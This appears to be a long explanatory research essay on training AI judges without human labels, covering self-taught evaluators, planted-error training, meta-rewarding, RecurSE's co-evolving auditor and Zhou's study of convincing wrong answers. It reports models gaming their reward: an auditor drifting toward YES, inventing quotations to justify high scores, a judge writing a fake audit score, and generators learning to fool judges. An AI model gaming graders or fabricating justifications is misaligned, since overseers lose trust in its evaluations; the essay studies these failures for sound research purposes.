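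In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis defined a set of statements as coherent if each becomes more probable given the rest, which resembles mutual predictability. Olsson (2007) illustrates this with the statements that a man was at the scene of a crime, owns the right kind of weapon and has paid money into his bank account. Lewis compared coherence to agreement among witnesses, which he thought could make a story very probable. But *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* notes that he thought the reports also needed some credibility of their own. Laurence BonJour objected in 1985 that if enough independent witnesses agreed, their story would be convincing even if none of them had been credible beforehand.

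A small calculation helps to settle this. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and two witnesses independently name the same one. Each witness is right with probability r, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine suspects. The probability that the named suspect is guilty is

r² / (r² + 9 · ((1 − r)/9)²).

If each witness is right 30% of the time, the probability that a report is correct rises from 30% to 62% when a second witness agrees. If each is right 10% of the time, which is chance, the probability stays at 10% however many witnesses agree. If each is right only 5% of the time, a second witness's agreement lowers it to about 2%. A second witness who merely repeats the first adds no evidence.

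So Lewis was right about witnesses whose reliability is known, but BonJour has a point when it is unknown. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely: both witnesses are right 20% of the time, or both are always wrong. A single report then leaves the probability that the suspect is guilty at 10%, but agreement raises it to 18%. The suspect is guilty 36% of the time when the better pair agree and never when the other pair agree. Both pairs agree equally often, so the average is 18%. Agreement helps here only because there was some chance that the witnesses were reliable to begin with, since it amplifies existing reliability and independence but doesn't create them.

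Even with independent witnesses who do better than chance, more coherence doesn't always mean a higher probability of truth. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Erik Olsson in 2005, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee this, even with everything else held equal. An example in the style of Bovens and Hartmann shows why. Three independent witnesses each report a different claim. Let x be the probability that a witness reports a claim if it is false, divided by the probability if it is true. If aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i of the claims are false, the probability that all three are true after the reports is

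a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

Here are two sets of claims with the same prior probability of being entirely true:

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, weak witnesses (x = 0.9) | All true, strong witnesses (x = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 10% | 30% | 0% | 60% | 12.4% | 60.7% |
| Set B | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 12.0% | 67.2% |

Set A is more likely to be true if the witnesses are weak, and set B if they are strong. A measure of coherence depends only on how the claims relate to one another, so it ranks the same set higher in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

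### How independent a model's verdicts are

ICM makes the model's verdicts on different items agree with one another. On GSM8K, the model was right about 61% of the time when given randomly labelled examples, so making its verdicts agree could raise accuracy further. On the sun poems, each verdict was at chance, and so was the result. On the political statements, the verdicts were more reliable about political leaning than about truth, so making them agree pushed the labels towards political leaning.

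Independence is harder to assess, and none of the experiments with ICM measured the correlation between the errors in different verdicts. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between repeated estimates from a Gemma model, which makes two estimates worth 1.005 independent ones. Those appear to be repeated estimates of the same item, and verdicts on different items should be less correlated. But even a weak correlation matters when there are many verdicts. By the usual formula, n verdicts with an average correlation of ρ between their errors are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so 2,560 verdicts are worth about 96 if ρ is 0.01 and only 10 if ρ is 0.1.

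The search also makes the labels less independent, because it chooses each one to be predictable from the others. Their agreement is therefore partly a product of the search, and a high score can't be taken as a sign that they are right. In Shrivastava and colleagues' run on Alpaca, fewer than half of the final labels were right, even though the script was still using the same score to accept or reject changes.

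## Training a judge on answers made worse on purpose

Majority voting and ICM both build their labels from the model's own answers or verdicts. A developer can also get a label without a verdict, by making one of two answers worse on purpose and recording which one. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta trained a judge this way in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), and several later methods build on their work.

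Suppose a user asks how to keep basil alive indoors over the winter. A model answers, then changes the request slightly, to how to dry basil for the winter, and answers that too. The second answer may be just as fluent and accurate, but it is a poor reply to the original request. A round of training goes as follows:

1. For each of about 20,000 requests, a model writes a normal answer and a misdirected one.
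2. The judge sees both answers in random order and writes 15 evaluations, each with some reasoning and a verdict.
3. A script keeps one evaluation whose verdict matches the known label, and drops the pair if there is none.
4. Training on the kept evaluations produces the next judge. Each round starts again from the original weights.

The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% in the first round and 88.3% by the fifth. This was better than GPT-4 at the time, which scored 84.3%. The table compares this judge with the same model trained for four rounds on human labels from the HelpSteer2 data set.

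| RewardBench category | Before training | Misdirected answers | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.6% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Chat Hard | 58.9% | 84.2% | 77.2% |
| Safety | 69.2% | 91.5% | 91.6% |
| Reasoning | 78.5% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| Overall | 75.4% | 88.3% | 87.0% |

The training requests all came from a "reasoning" category, yet reasoning improved by only 2.5 points while Chat Hard improved by 25. Many of the Chat Hard pairs include a polished answer to a slightly different request, which is the same flaw the training pairs contain. This similarity can't fully explain the gain, because one round of the same method with coding requests left Chat Hard at 55.9%, slightly below where it began.

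The gains were much smaller on ordinary answers that people had compared. Agreement with human verdicts rose from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, and from 65.5% to 71.0% on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. People disagree with one another about such answers, which limits how high any judge can score.

Some of the information came from outside the model being trained. Real users wrote the requests, and another model, Mixtral, selected them, wrote both answers and supplied the evaluations for the first round. Mixtral's answers don't seem to have mattered much, since training on pairs that Llama-3 wrote itself gave 83.5% after one round, almost the same as training on Mixtral's. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) places self-trained judges between judges that rely on human evaluation and rewards that need none.

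### Why the label costs less than the skill

Adding a flaw to an answer is easier than detecting it, just as multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than factoring 8,051. A script that changes a date in a biography can record which version it changed, but a judge comparing the two versions has to know the correct date or work out which date conflicts with the rest of the text.

The judge can therefore learn something from the label it could not have worked out for itself. Most of this information comes from computation, the second explanation, because the pipeline runs the calculation in the easy direction when it makes the pair, while the judge has to run it in the hard direction. But the label only records which answer the pipeline changed, so treating it as a verdict on quality requires assuming that the change made the answer worse. *BabelJudge* (2026), which tests judges on deliberately damaged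 answers, states this assumption explicitly. The assumption comes from the people who designed the change, so it is a small outside signal, much like the rule for scoring an empty pile in the stone game.

The assumption that the altered answer is worse fails when the original answer was already wrong. Suppose a model describes a red bus in a photograph as blue. When told to change a detail, it changes the colour to red, and the pipeline labels the correct description as the worse one. These labels can't correct the error that led to the original answer, and training on them may strengthen it.

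### What labels that are 90% right can teach

Suppose 90% of a pipeline's labels are right and the judge starts at 70% accuracy. By the formula from the coin example, each label carries 0.53 bits of information about which answer is better, and each of the judge's verdicts carries 0.12 bits.

If the label errors are random, the judge can become more accurate than its labels. Among five pairs with the same kind of flaw, the majority label is correct 99% of the time. A judge that learns the pattern instead of memorising individual labels could in principle reach 100% accuracy, provided the answers contain enough evidence of the flaw.

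Now suppose that the errors are systematic. One pair in ten involves a vague request, the altered request is clearer, and the answer to it is more useful even to the original user. The label marks that answer as worse, so it is wrong every time. The judge learns to prefer the worse answer for vague requests and the better one otherwise, so its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. More pairs would not help, because they would repeat the same error. If vague requests make up 40% of the judge's later work, its accuracy on that work is 60%, below the 70% it started with.

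| Label errors | Agreement with the pipeline's labels | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy with 40% vague requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Systematic | 100% | 90% | 60% |

A developer who had only the pipeline's labels to test with would choose the wrong judge.

Keeping only the evaluations that match the label helps less than one might expect. If the judge gets one attempt per pair, it agrees with a right label on 63% of the pairs and with a wrong one on 3%, so 95% of the kept verdicts are right. But if it gets 15 attempts and its mistakes are random, it will eventually match almost any wrong label, and the share of kept verdicts that are right falls back to 90%. If it makes the same mistake on every attempt, the share stays at 95%, but the kept set contains no correct verdicts on the pairs it gets wrong, so the judge can improve on those only by applying what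 it learns from other pairs.

Real labels can be far less accurate than 90%. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained one model to invent tasks, a second to solve them and a third to judge the solutions. They didn't make any answers worse on purpose, but they also based the labels on how each answer was produced, and had Claude Opus 4.8 check the labels. One type of pair ranks the solver's answer above the task-writer's own attempt, because only the solver was trained to answer. Claude agreed with 87.9% of these labels at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. The other type ranks an answer the models assembled from solved subtasks above one the solver wrote in a single attempt. Claude agreed with only 21.1% of these labels in the first round, but with 70–80% in later rounds, when the solver had become good enough at the subtasks.

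Training used equal numbers of both types, so only about 55% of the first round's labels agreed with Claude's verdicts. The judge still improved over the whole run, from 92.6% to 94.0% on RM-Bench, a separate test. Its accuracy rose most, from 85.1% to 89.9%, on pairs where the better answer has the plainer style. Each round used only about 500 pairs, which may have limited the damage from the early labels. The judge was also an existing reward model (a model trained to score answers), so it had already learned from other preference data before the loop began.

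### Judges of images and text

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu et al., 2025) extended the method to Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text. The model wrote all the answers to 100,000 prompts from a public collection. For descriptions and other long answers, it wrote two versions, then changed one or two details in one of them, such as a number or a colour. For questions with short answers, it answered 16 times, and a script paired the most common answer with a different one, provided at least five attempts agreed. A majority vote therefore decided which short answer was labelled as better, so those labels are only as reliable as the vote.

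The judge then compared each pair in both orders, and a script kept the pair only if the judge chose the expected answer both times. Lin and colleagues ran four rounds and tested the judge on two sets of human and reference verdicts:

| Test | Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | General instructions | 29.7% | 50.3% |
| | Invented details | 30.4% | 51.4% |
| | Reasoning | 54.9% | 59.6% |
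| Multimodal RewardBench | General | 59.0% | 59.1% |
| | Knowledge | 50.6% | 55.6% |
| | Reasoning | 51.7% | 53.1% |
| | Safety | 31.7% | 32.9% |
| | Questions about images | 56.5% | 68.9% |

The judge's overall scores rose from 38.3% to 53.8% on the first test and from 49.9% to 53.9% on the second. Random guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so on the first test the untrained judge must often have preferred the worse answer or failed to give a usable verdict. Much of its gain there only raised it to about chance. Its accuracy on questions about images is better evidence that it learned to judge.

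The safety score hardly changed, and Lin and colleagues point out that their pipeline never produced toxic or biased answers to learn from. The score in the general category stayed flat, but accuracy rose from 54% to 64% on one source of its pairs and fell from 58% to 52% on another, NoCaps, which has more varied photographs than the training data.

The share of pairs that the model judged correctly in both orders rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round. Guessing would give about 25%. These low shares may mean that the model could plant errors it could not yet reliably find, as expected from the argument about spoiling and detecting. Wrong labels would also lower the share, and we can't separate the two causes without measuring the labels' accuracy.

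Lin and colleagues also tried using true answers instead of majority answers for the short questions, and the judge did worse. This was partly because fewer pairs survived the check, leaving less training data, but a smaller difference remained when the amounts of data were equal. They suggest that a right verdict can come with bad reasoning. In one example, the judge chose the correct transcription of a number because the answer contained more description, and missed the extra digit in the other answer. But majority answers have the same weakness, so this doesn't explain why training with them worked better.

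Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, started from captions known to be right, which are an outside signal. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to change an object, attribute, count or relation in each caption, judge the result and try to repair it. Its average score on four tests of fine detail rose from 83.2% to 86.9%, compared with 85.0% for training on a fixed set of altered captions. The largest gains were on attributes and relations, both of which it had practised changing. On ViVerBench, a more general test of visual judging, accuracy fell from 55.2% to 53.0%. Huang and colleagues also warn that a judge trained this way can reinforce its own errors of perception.

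### Flaws that nobody planted

In practice, a judge has to find mistakes that nobody made on purpose. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on planted errors helps with this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They planted errors in worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudokus, and followed each error with a remark that it was a mistake and then the correct step. They trained three small models on these solutions, then showed the models solutions cut off just after the first error and checked whether they flagged it.

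The models usually flagged planted errors but often missed natural ones, which are the errors models make when solving the problems normally. On Sudoku, a Qwen model flagged 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, a Gemma model flagged 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. The best result was from Qwen on multiplication, with 100% and 78%.

The natural errors were of the same kind as the planted ones but tended to occur in different steps. For each of 100 natural multiplication errors, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted ones, and for at least 95 of the 100 they found an exact copy. A script plants errors at random, mostly in steps that the model can do correctly, so the model can find them by redoing the step. Natural errors tend to occur in steps that the model gets wrong, and redoing such a step may produce the same wrong result.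 When Qwen failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

These were very small models catching errors partway through a solution, and a larger model that judges finished answers might do better. However, Wang and colleagues' small gain on MT-Bench is consistent with the small models' results. More natural-looking flaws might help, but models aren't always good at making them. When Wu and colleagues asked language models to write realistic errors, the models often labeled the error or wrote an implausible one. This may be why Wang and colleagues got a weaker judge (80.7% on RewardBench instead of 83.8%) when they asked directly for bad answers.

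Other groups combine planted flaws with labels from outside. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) adds improved and degraded versions of tutors' replies to data based on human annotations. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one strong model rewrites each labelled answer to flip its label, and another checks the result. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on single answers, using a score that gives equal weight to both verdicts. Training only on pairs of original and rewritten answers raised the score from 74.5 to just 75.9, perhaps because comparing two answers is a different task from judging one. Training on the labelled answers alone raised it to 87.9, and training on both raised it to 90.4.

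One remedy is to train the judge on the mistakes that models actually make, but someone or something has to find them first, which is the skill the judge was supposed to learn. No script has a record of where these mistakes are, because no script inserted them.

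## A judge that grades its own grading

One way to train a judge on mistakes that nobody planted is to have a model grade the judge's evaluations. The grader can be the judge itself, in a second role. This idea grew out of experiments in which a model scored its own answers.

### From self-rewarding to meta-rewarding

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging built from human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new request and scored each out of 5, and the researchers trained it to prefer its highest-scored answer to its lowest.

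Before training on judging examples, the model's rankings of pairs of answers matched people's 65.1% of the time. The examples, which came from human rankings, raised this by 13.6 points to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training added another 3.0 points, raising it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The self-training data contained almost nothing that looked like judging, so Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it became better at following instructions in general. They also used another model, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop training, so even these 3 points depended partly on outside information. The wording of the judging prompt mattered far more than self-training. Before the judging examples, a prompt that awarded points for separate qualities gave 65.1% agreement, and one that offered a multiple-choice scale gave 26.6%.

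That loop rewarded good answers but not good judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, the meta-judge. The same model, now Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote answers, scored them, and compared pairs of its own evaluations to decide which was more accurate. It then trained on its preferences between answers and between evaluations.

The judge's agreement with human rankings started at 63.2%, fell to 57.7% after one round and rose to 66.6% after the second. The researchers then stopped training the judge and continued training on the answers alone, and agreement fell to 63.0%. The test had only 190 prompts, so some of this movement may be due to chance. The meta-judge had also developed a bias toward higher scores. When two evaluations gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average score the judge gave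 rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

### How RecurSE trains a judge

RecurSE, a method that researchers at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Meituan published in August 2026, has the judge apply a list of specific rules. In one example, the answer solves a counting problem and every sentence has to begin with the word "highway". As Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *RECURSE*, each training step goes as follows:

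1. The judge reads a request, an answer and the rules. It writes out its reasoning and answers YES or NO for each rule. It does this eight times.
2. A copy of the same model, which we can call the auditor, reads the same material and one of the evaluations, and scores the evaluation from 0 to 4. A 4 means that every verdict is right and the reasoning is clear, and a 2 means that about half the verdicts are right.
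3. Training makes the evaluations with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
4. The auditor receives the judge's new weights.

The size of each push depends on how an evaluation's score sᵢ compares with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (sᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

If four evaluations score 4, 3, 3 and 2, their values of A are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 would give the same values, so an auditor that is equally strict or lenient with every evaluation does no harm. But if it gives them all the same score, the model has nothing to learn from.

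One model played all three roles in Meta-Rewarding, although Liu and colleagues list the method as relying on an external frozen judge. RecurSE differs from Meta-Rewarding because it trains only the judging and supplies a separate list of rules for each request.

### Why YES or NO failed

In the first design, the auditor also answered YES or NO for each rule, to say whether the judge had assessed it correctly. The reward was the share of YES answers. Because the two roles had the same weights and the same output format, training that made the judge say YES more often made the auditor say it more often too, which raised the reward. Liu and colleagues write the reward as

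S = aU + bB + noise,

where U is the quality of the reasoning, B is the tendency to say YES, and a and b are the weights of each. Training can raise S through either term, and B is much easier to raise than U.

A general tendency to say YES would raise all eight rewards equally and cancel out. For the shortcut to work, the auditor must also favour evaluations that contain more YES verdicts, as it would if it partly copied the verdicts in front of it. Replacing its answers with a single score from 0 to 4 removed the matching pattern. Between steps 10 and 100, the two designs developed like this:

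| Auditor's output | Share of YES verdicts | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES or NO per rule | 73.0% → 79.1% | 0.47 → 0.70 | 72.9% → 73.0% |
| One score from 0 to 4 | 70.7% → 69.5% | 0.48 → 0.66 | 72.4% → 78.7% |

The reward rose more in the design that failed. Without ground truth, a developer would have picked the wrong one.

Separate formats may be necessary here, but they aren't always enough. Meta-Rewarding also used different formats, with the judge giving a score and the meta-judge picking a winner, but the meta-judge still became biased toward high scores. RecurSE's rules probably help too, because checking whether every sentence begins with "highway" leaves less room for leniency than deciding whether an answer deserves a 4 or a 5. Liu and colleagues also had to prevent the judge from writing a fake audit score into its own evaluation.

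### What the judge gained, and when it stopped gaining

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-9B. Liu and colleagues chose the version from step 130 and continued training to step 200 to see what would happen. The hard validation set has about 250 rules for 100 prompts, and people checked the labels.

| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard validation set | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
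| All rules, same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| RubricBench (pairs of answers) | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| ProfBench (professional tasks) | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Summaries (correlation with human ratings) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

The 12.9-point gain on the hard set is much larger than the others. Liu and colleagues picked the set's rules partly because untrained models disagreed about them, and more consistent judging can help most on such rules. The last four tests are a better guide to what the judge learned in general, and accuracy on those rose by between 1.6 and 3.4 points. Two other models improved on the hard set at their selected steps, Qwen3.6-27B from 73.1% to 77.0% and Gemma-4-E4B from 55.9% to 61.1%.

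After step 130, the judge kept improving on the hard set but got worse on everything else. The auditor had begun to grade less accurately. Its average error, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 1.64 early in training to 1.03 at step 130, then rose to 1.32. Some of the early improvement was only in formatting, since 13% of its first outputs contained no readable score and each counted as an error of 4. Among readable scores, the error fell from about 1.3 to 0.9. Late in training, the auditor gave mediocre evaluations a 3 or 4 and sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score.

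### Frozen auditors, larger auditors and teachers

Liu and colleagues also trained the same judge with other sources of reward, and by having it imitate four other models' evaluations. Each cell shows the peak figure, then the figure from the end of training.

| Training signal | Hard set | RubricBench | HealthBench | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-moving copy | 73.7 / 75.9 | 79.1 / 77.8 | 85.9 / 82.9 | 0.441 / 0.345 |
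| Frozen copy of the starting model | 62.7 / 61.3 | 76.5 / 77.8 | 85.0 / 76.0 | 0.442 / 0.454 |
| Frozen Qwen3.6-27B | 73.1 / 72.4 | 79.9 / 79.4 | 79.8 / 79.7 | 0.471 / 0.459 |
| Agreement with the majority | 65.3 / 56.5 | 73.1 / 73.0 | 82.5 / 83.5 | 0.447 / 0.435 |
| Imitating 6,400 evaluations | 64.2 | 76.2 | 81.0 | 0.329 |
| Imitating 17,000 evaluations | 70.2 | 77.1 | 83.5 | 0.394 |

The co-moving copy beat the frozen one by 11 points on the hard set but by less than one point on HealthBench, and the two tied on summaries. Neither copy adds new information, so the difference must come from computation. As the judge improves, its eight evaluations differ in subtler ways, and the starting model may no longer be able to tell which is best.

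Liu and colleagues conclude that a larger external auditor can't replace co-evolution, but their figures don't support this so clearly. The 27B auditor produced a better judge than co-evolution did on RubricBench and summaries, two of the three tests outside the validation set. On HealthBench, the third, its judge did much worse and ended up below its starting point. The paper's significance tests cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, so we don't know how much these results would change in a second run.

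Majority voting ended below where it started on the hard set. If auditing's gain came only from pushing the judge towards its usual verdict, voting should have worked about as well. Reading the reasoning seems to find errors that counting verdicts misses.

The teachers' evaluations came from outside and could have carried a lot of new information, yet imitating them worked less well. Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed set of examples soon becomes too easy, while the judge's own fresh evaluations always include some that are difficult for it. This is plausible, but the comparison also changed the training method from reinforcement learning to imitation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fresh examples.

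Other experiments compare frozen judges with judges updated alongside the generator, measuring how good the generator becomes. In J-Zero, Chu and colleagues found that freezing the judge made no difference for about three rounds. After that the solver stopped improving, and finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. J-Zero's judge trains on labels that don't depend on its own scores, which makes its updates safer than RecurSE's. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports that freezing the model that criticises an agent's actions lowered final performance in every environment tested. On a simulated shopping site, the frozen critic did well early but then fell behind.

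There are also reasons to freeze a judge. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models for chemistry, kept its judge fixed because a changing reward can destabilise training and makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained one small model to write, compare and repair programs. It solved more of its training problems, but its score on a separate test fell from 79.6% to 77.1%, while a model trained only to write programs stayed at 79.6%. The difference is about four of 164 problems in a single run. Nearly all the extra training was in repairing programs, so the result is evidence about sharing weights between roles more than about judging.

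### What came from outside

No label or stronger model entered RecurSE's reward, but the loop had several outside inputs.

The rules came from an existing collection, RubricHub, and describe what a good answer to each request must contain. Working that out is a large part of judging. Researchers wrote the auditing rubric, which defines each score from 0 to 4 and directs the auditor to focus on whether each verdict is correct. Liu and colleagues say the answers came from 16 models, though their list has 18 names. Most of these are not the model in training. The judge was not told which model wrote which answer, so the answers carried no labels, but they could still contain facts and solutions that the judge had not known.

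The fourth input was the validation set of 100 human-checked prompts. Every ten steps, Liu and colleagues calculated

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3,

where A is the judge's accuracy on these prompts and e is the auditor's average error divided by 4. The auditor's error counts twice because training depends on the difference between two scores, and each of them can be wrong. At step 130, V was about 0.74. By step 200, A had risen but e had risen more, and V was down to about 0.70.

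With 200 steps there are 20 versions to choose from, so the choice gives at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. The true figure is probably lower, because neighbouring versions are almost interchangeable. When Liu and colleagues repeated the calculation with a third of the prompts left out, the result was step 130 or 140 every time.

### Whether four bits can matter

Stopping at step 130 instead of step 200 improved the judge's accuracy on HealthBench by 3 percentage points, or roughly 90 more correct verdicts across 2,951 rules. Using 4.3 bits to tell the judge answers directly would have covered about four rules.

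This is not a contradiction, because the model at step 130 could already produce the 90 answers. The bits only specified which version of the model to keep, much as a single bit corrected the reversed judge in the coin example. A small signal can have a large effect when it selects between states that already contain a lot of information. Zhang and colleagues found that their small base model could partly predict another judge's marks before any training, which gives some reason to think that judges start out with a good deal of information to select from.

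The stopping choice preserved the judge's gains, but it can't explain why the judge improved. The labels had not influenced any weight by step 130, so the gains up to that point came from the model, the rules, the answers and the computation.

Liu and colleagues' stopping rule helped Qwen3.5-9B much more than Gemma. They compared each stopping rule with the best result that any saved version achieved on each of the four outside tests. For Qwen3.5-9B, their rule fell short by 1.2 points on average, while running to the end fell short by 5.5. More than half of that difference comes from the summary test, where they seem to count 0.01 of correlation as one point. For Gemma, the two shortfalls were 0.5 and just under 1.0.

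What the labels measured also mattered. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the same 100 prompts would have meant stopping Qwen3.5-9B at step 180, with an average shortfall of 5.4 points, almost as bad as never stopping. This choice also provides up to 4.3 bits, but they are much less useful.

The 4.3 bits don't include the other decisions that depended on ground truth. Choosing a score from 0 to 4 over YES or NO takes only one bit, but it decided whether the loop worked or learned almost nothing. Developers make many such choices, and papers don't always report the ones that failed.

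### The judge that rejected everything

Li and colleagues, who derived the limit on what a closed loop can learn, conclude from it that in practice a signal has to stay stable to count as external. They write that an evaluator that changes along with the model "closes the loop and triggers degradation". They cite an Anthropic system in which one agent builds software and a separate, unchanging agent evaluates it, which worked better than having a single agent do both. This supports separating the roles, but it is only weak evidence about training, since the evaluator never learned anything.

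Their own case, the judge that came to reject nearly everything, is closer to RecurSE. Each round's criticisms looked reasonable when read alone, but a small bias repeated every round is enough to cause this drift. If every retraining turns a tenth of the remaining acceptances into rejections and never turns a rejection into an acceptance, an acceptance rate of 50% falls to 6% after 20 rounds.

Much of the apparent conflict with RecurSE comes from differences between the two loops. The drifting judge had to infer what the user wanted, so its standards could shift along with its verdicts, while RecurSE's rules stayed fixed. Li and colleagues count fixed rubrics as an external signal, so by their definition RecurSE is an open loop, even though its reward comes from a copy of the model that changes along with it.

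The rewards also work differently. RecurSE compares evaluations of the same answer with one another, so the rewards wouldn't change if the auditor became harsher towards all of them. This removes one source of drift, but the YES/NO design showed that it doesn't protect against a preference for one kind of verdict. Finally, Liu and colleagues stopped in time. After step 130, their reward no longer tracks the truth and the judge gets worse on most tests, much as Li and colleagues would predict.

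The judge audited by the frozen copy gained almost nothing on the hard set and ended 6.5 points below its starting level on HealthBench, even though the frozen copy should have been the safer auditor if stability were what mattered. The theorem doesn't favour either copy, because both come from the same starting model, so the advice to keep the judge fixed goes further than the theorem. That advice fits the results for the frozen 27B model better. That model brought in outside information, and the judge it audited declined very little between its peak and the end of training.

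Nobody has yet run RecurSE without its rules, or given the drifting judge a fixed list. Either experiment would help show whether the fixed rules or the comparison between evaluations kept RecurSE from drifting for its first 130 steps.

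## When the judge rewards convincing errors

Even a judge that never changes can do damage, because a generator trained on its verdicts also learns from the wrong answers the judge accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how much damage this can do on school mathematics problems, using an answer key that neither the generator nor the judge saw.

### A higher pass rate and the same accuracy

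Qwen3-4B was both the generator and the judge. As generator, it had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode off, which limited its accuracy on the GSM8K test to 21%. In each of two rounds, it answered 128 training questions four times each. As judge, it scored every answer from 0 to 1 without a correct answer to compare it with, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. Training then favoured passing answers over failing answers to the same question.

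Over three runs, the share of test answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%.

About two thirds of the final gap existed before any training. Of every 1,000 answers from the untrained model, 209 were right. The judge passed 201 of those and 515 of the 791 wrong ones, so most of the answers it passed were wrong.

Either the judge had become more lenient or the answers had become more convincing. To find out which, Zhou froze the original judge and had it score wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had become more convincing. The later ones it accepted were shorter on average and neatly set out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

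As a control, Zhou ran the same training with rewards from the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not the training method. The small gain also shows that the generator could learn little from this set-up even when every reward was correct.

The inflation doesn't always happen. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B in both roles, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

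### Why low accuracy leaves more room

Let a be the generator's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate. The pass rate is a·t + (1 − a)·f, so

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t) ≤ 1 − a.

Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it holds for any judge, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. What the experiments could test is how close the gap comes to the limit:

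| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, on a variant of GSM8K | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The headline result depends heavily on reasoning being suppressed. With reasoning allowed, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, which is poor judging. But so few answers were wrong that about nine in ten of the answers it accepted would have been right.

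Zhou suppressed the reasoning to lower accuracy without changing the task, but hard tasks also lower accuracy on their own. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 30% of recent programming problems, even though it could reason at length. Before any training, it accepted 45% of its wrong programs when acting as judge, and its pass rate was 27.5 points above its accuracy. When the judge picked its favourite of 16 programs for each problem, that gap reached 59 points, and the chosen programs worked 29% of the time, compared with 27% for a random choice. Models are therefore exposed to this problem when they are weak at the task, which can happen even to a very capable model if the task is hard enough.

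### Why a panel of judges didn't help

An obvious defence is to ask other judges. Zhou showed the 4B model's answers to several judges that were not used in its training. The table gives the share of wrong answers each accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
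| Unanimous panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the panel's best run. Its average after training was 65% over three runs. In the best run it accepted 64% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was right.

Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their errors were unrelated, three judges would all accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but three of these judges do so 26% of the time. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the figure rises to 51%.

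In general, if qᵢ(s) is the chance that judge i accepts a wrong answer of plausibility s, and every qᵢ rises with s, then

E[q₁(s)·q₂(s)·q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)]·E[q₂(s)]·E[q₃(s)].

Zhou also proves that under any voting rule where an extra vote in favour can never count against an answer, making the wrong answers more plausible can't lower the share that is accepted. A bigger panel doesn't help either. Twenty of the judges in the example would unanimously accept only about 1% of the plausible wrong answers, but they would also reject nearly all the right answers that looked no more plausible.

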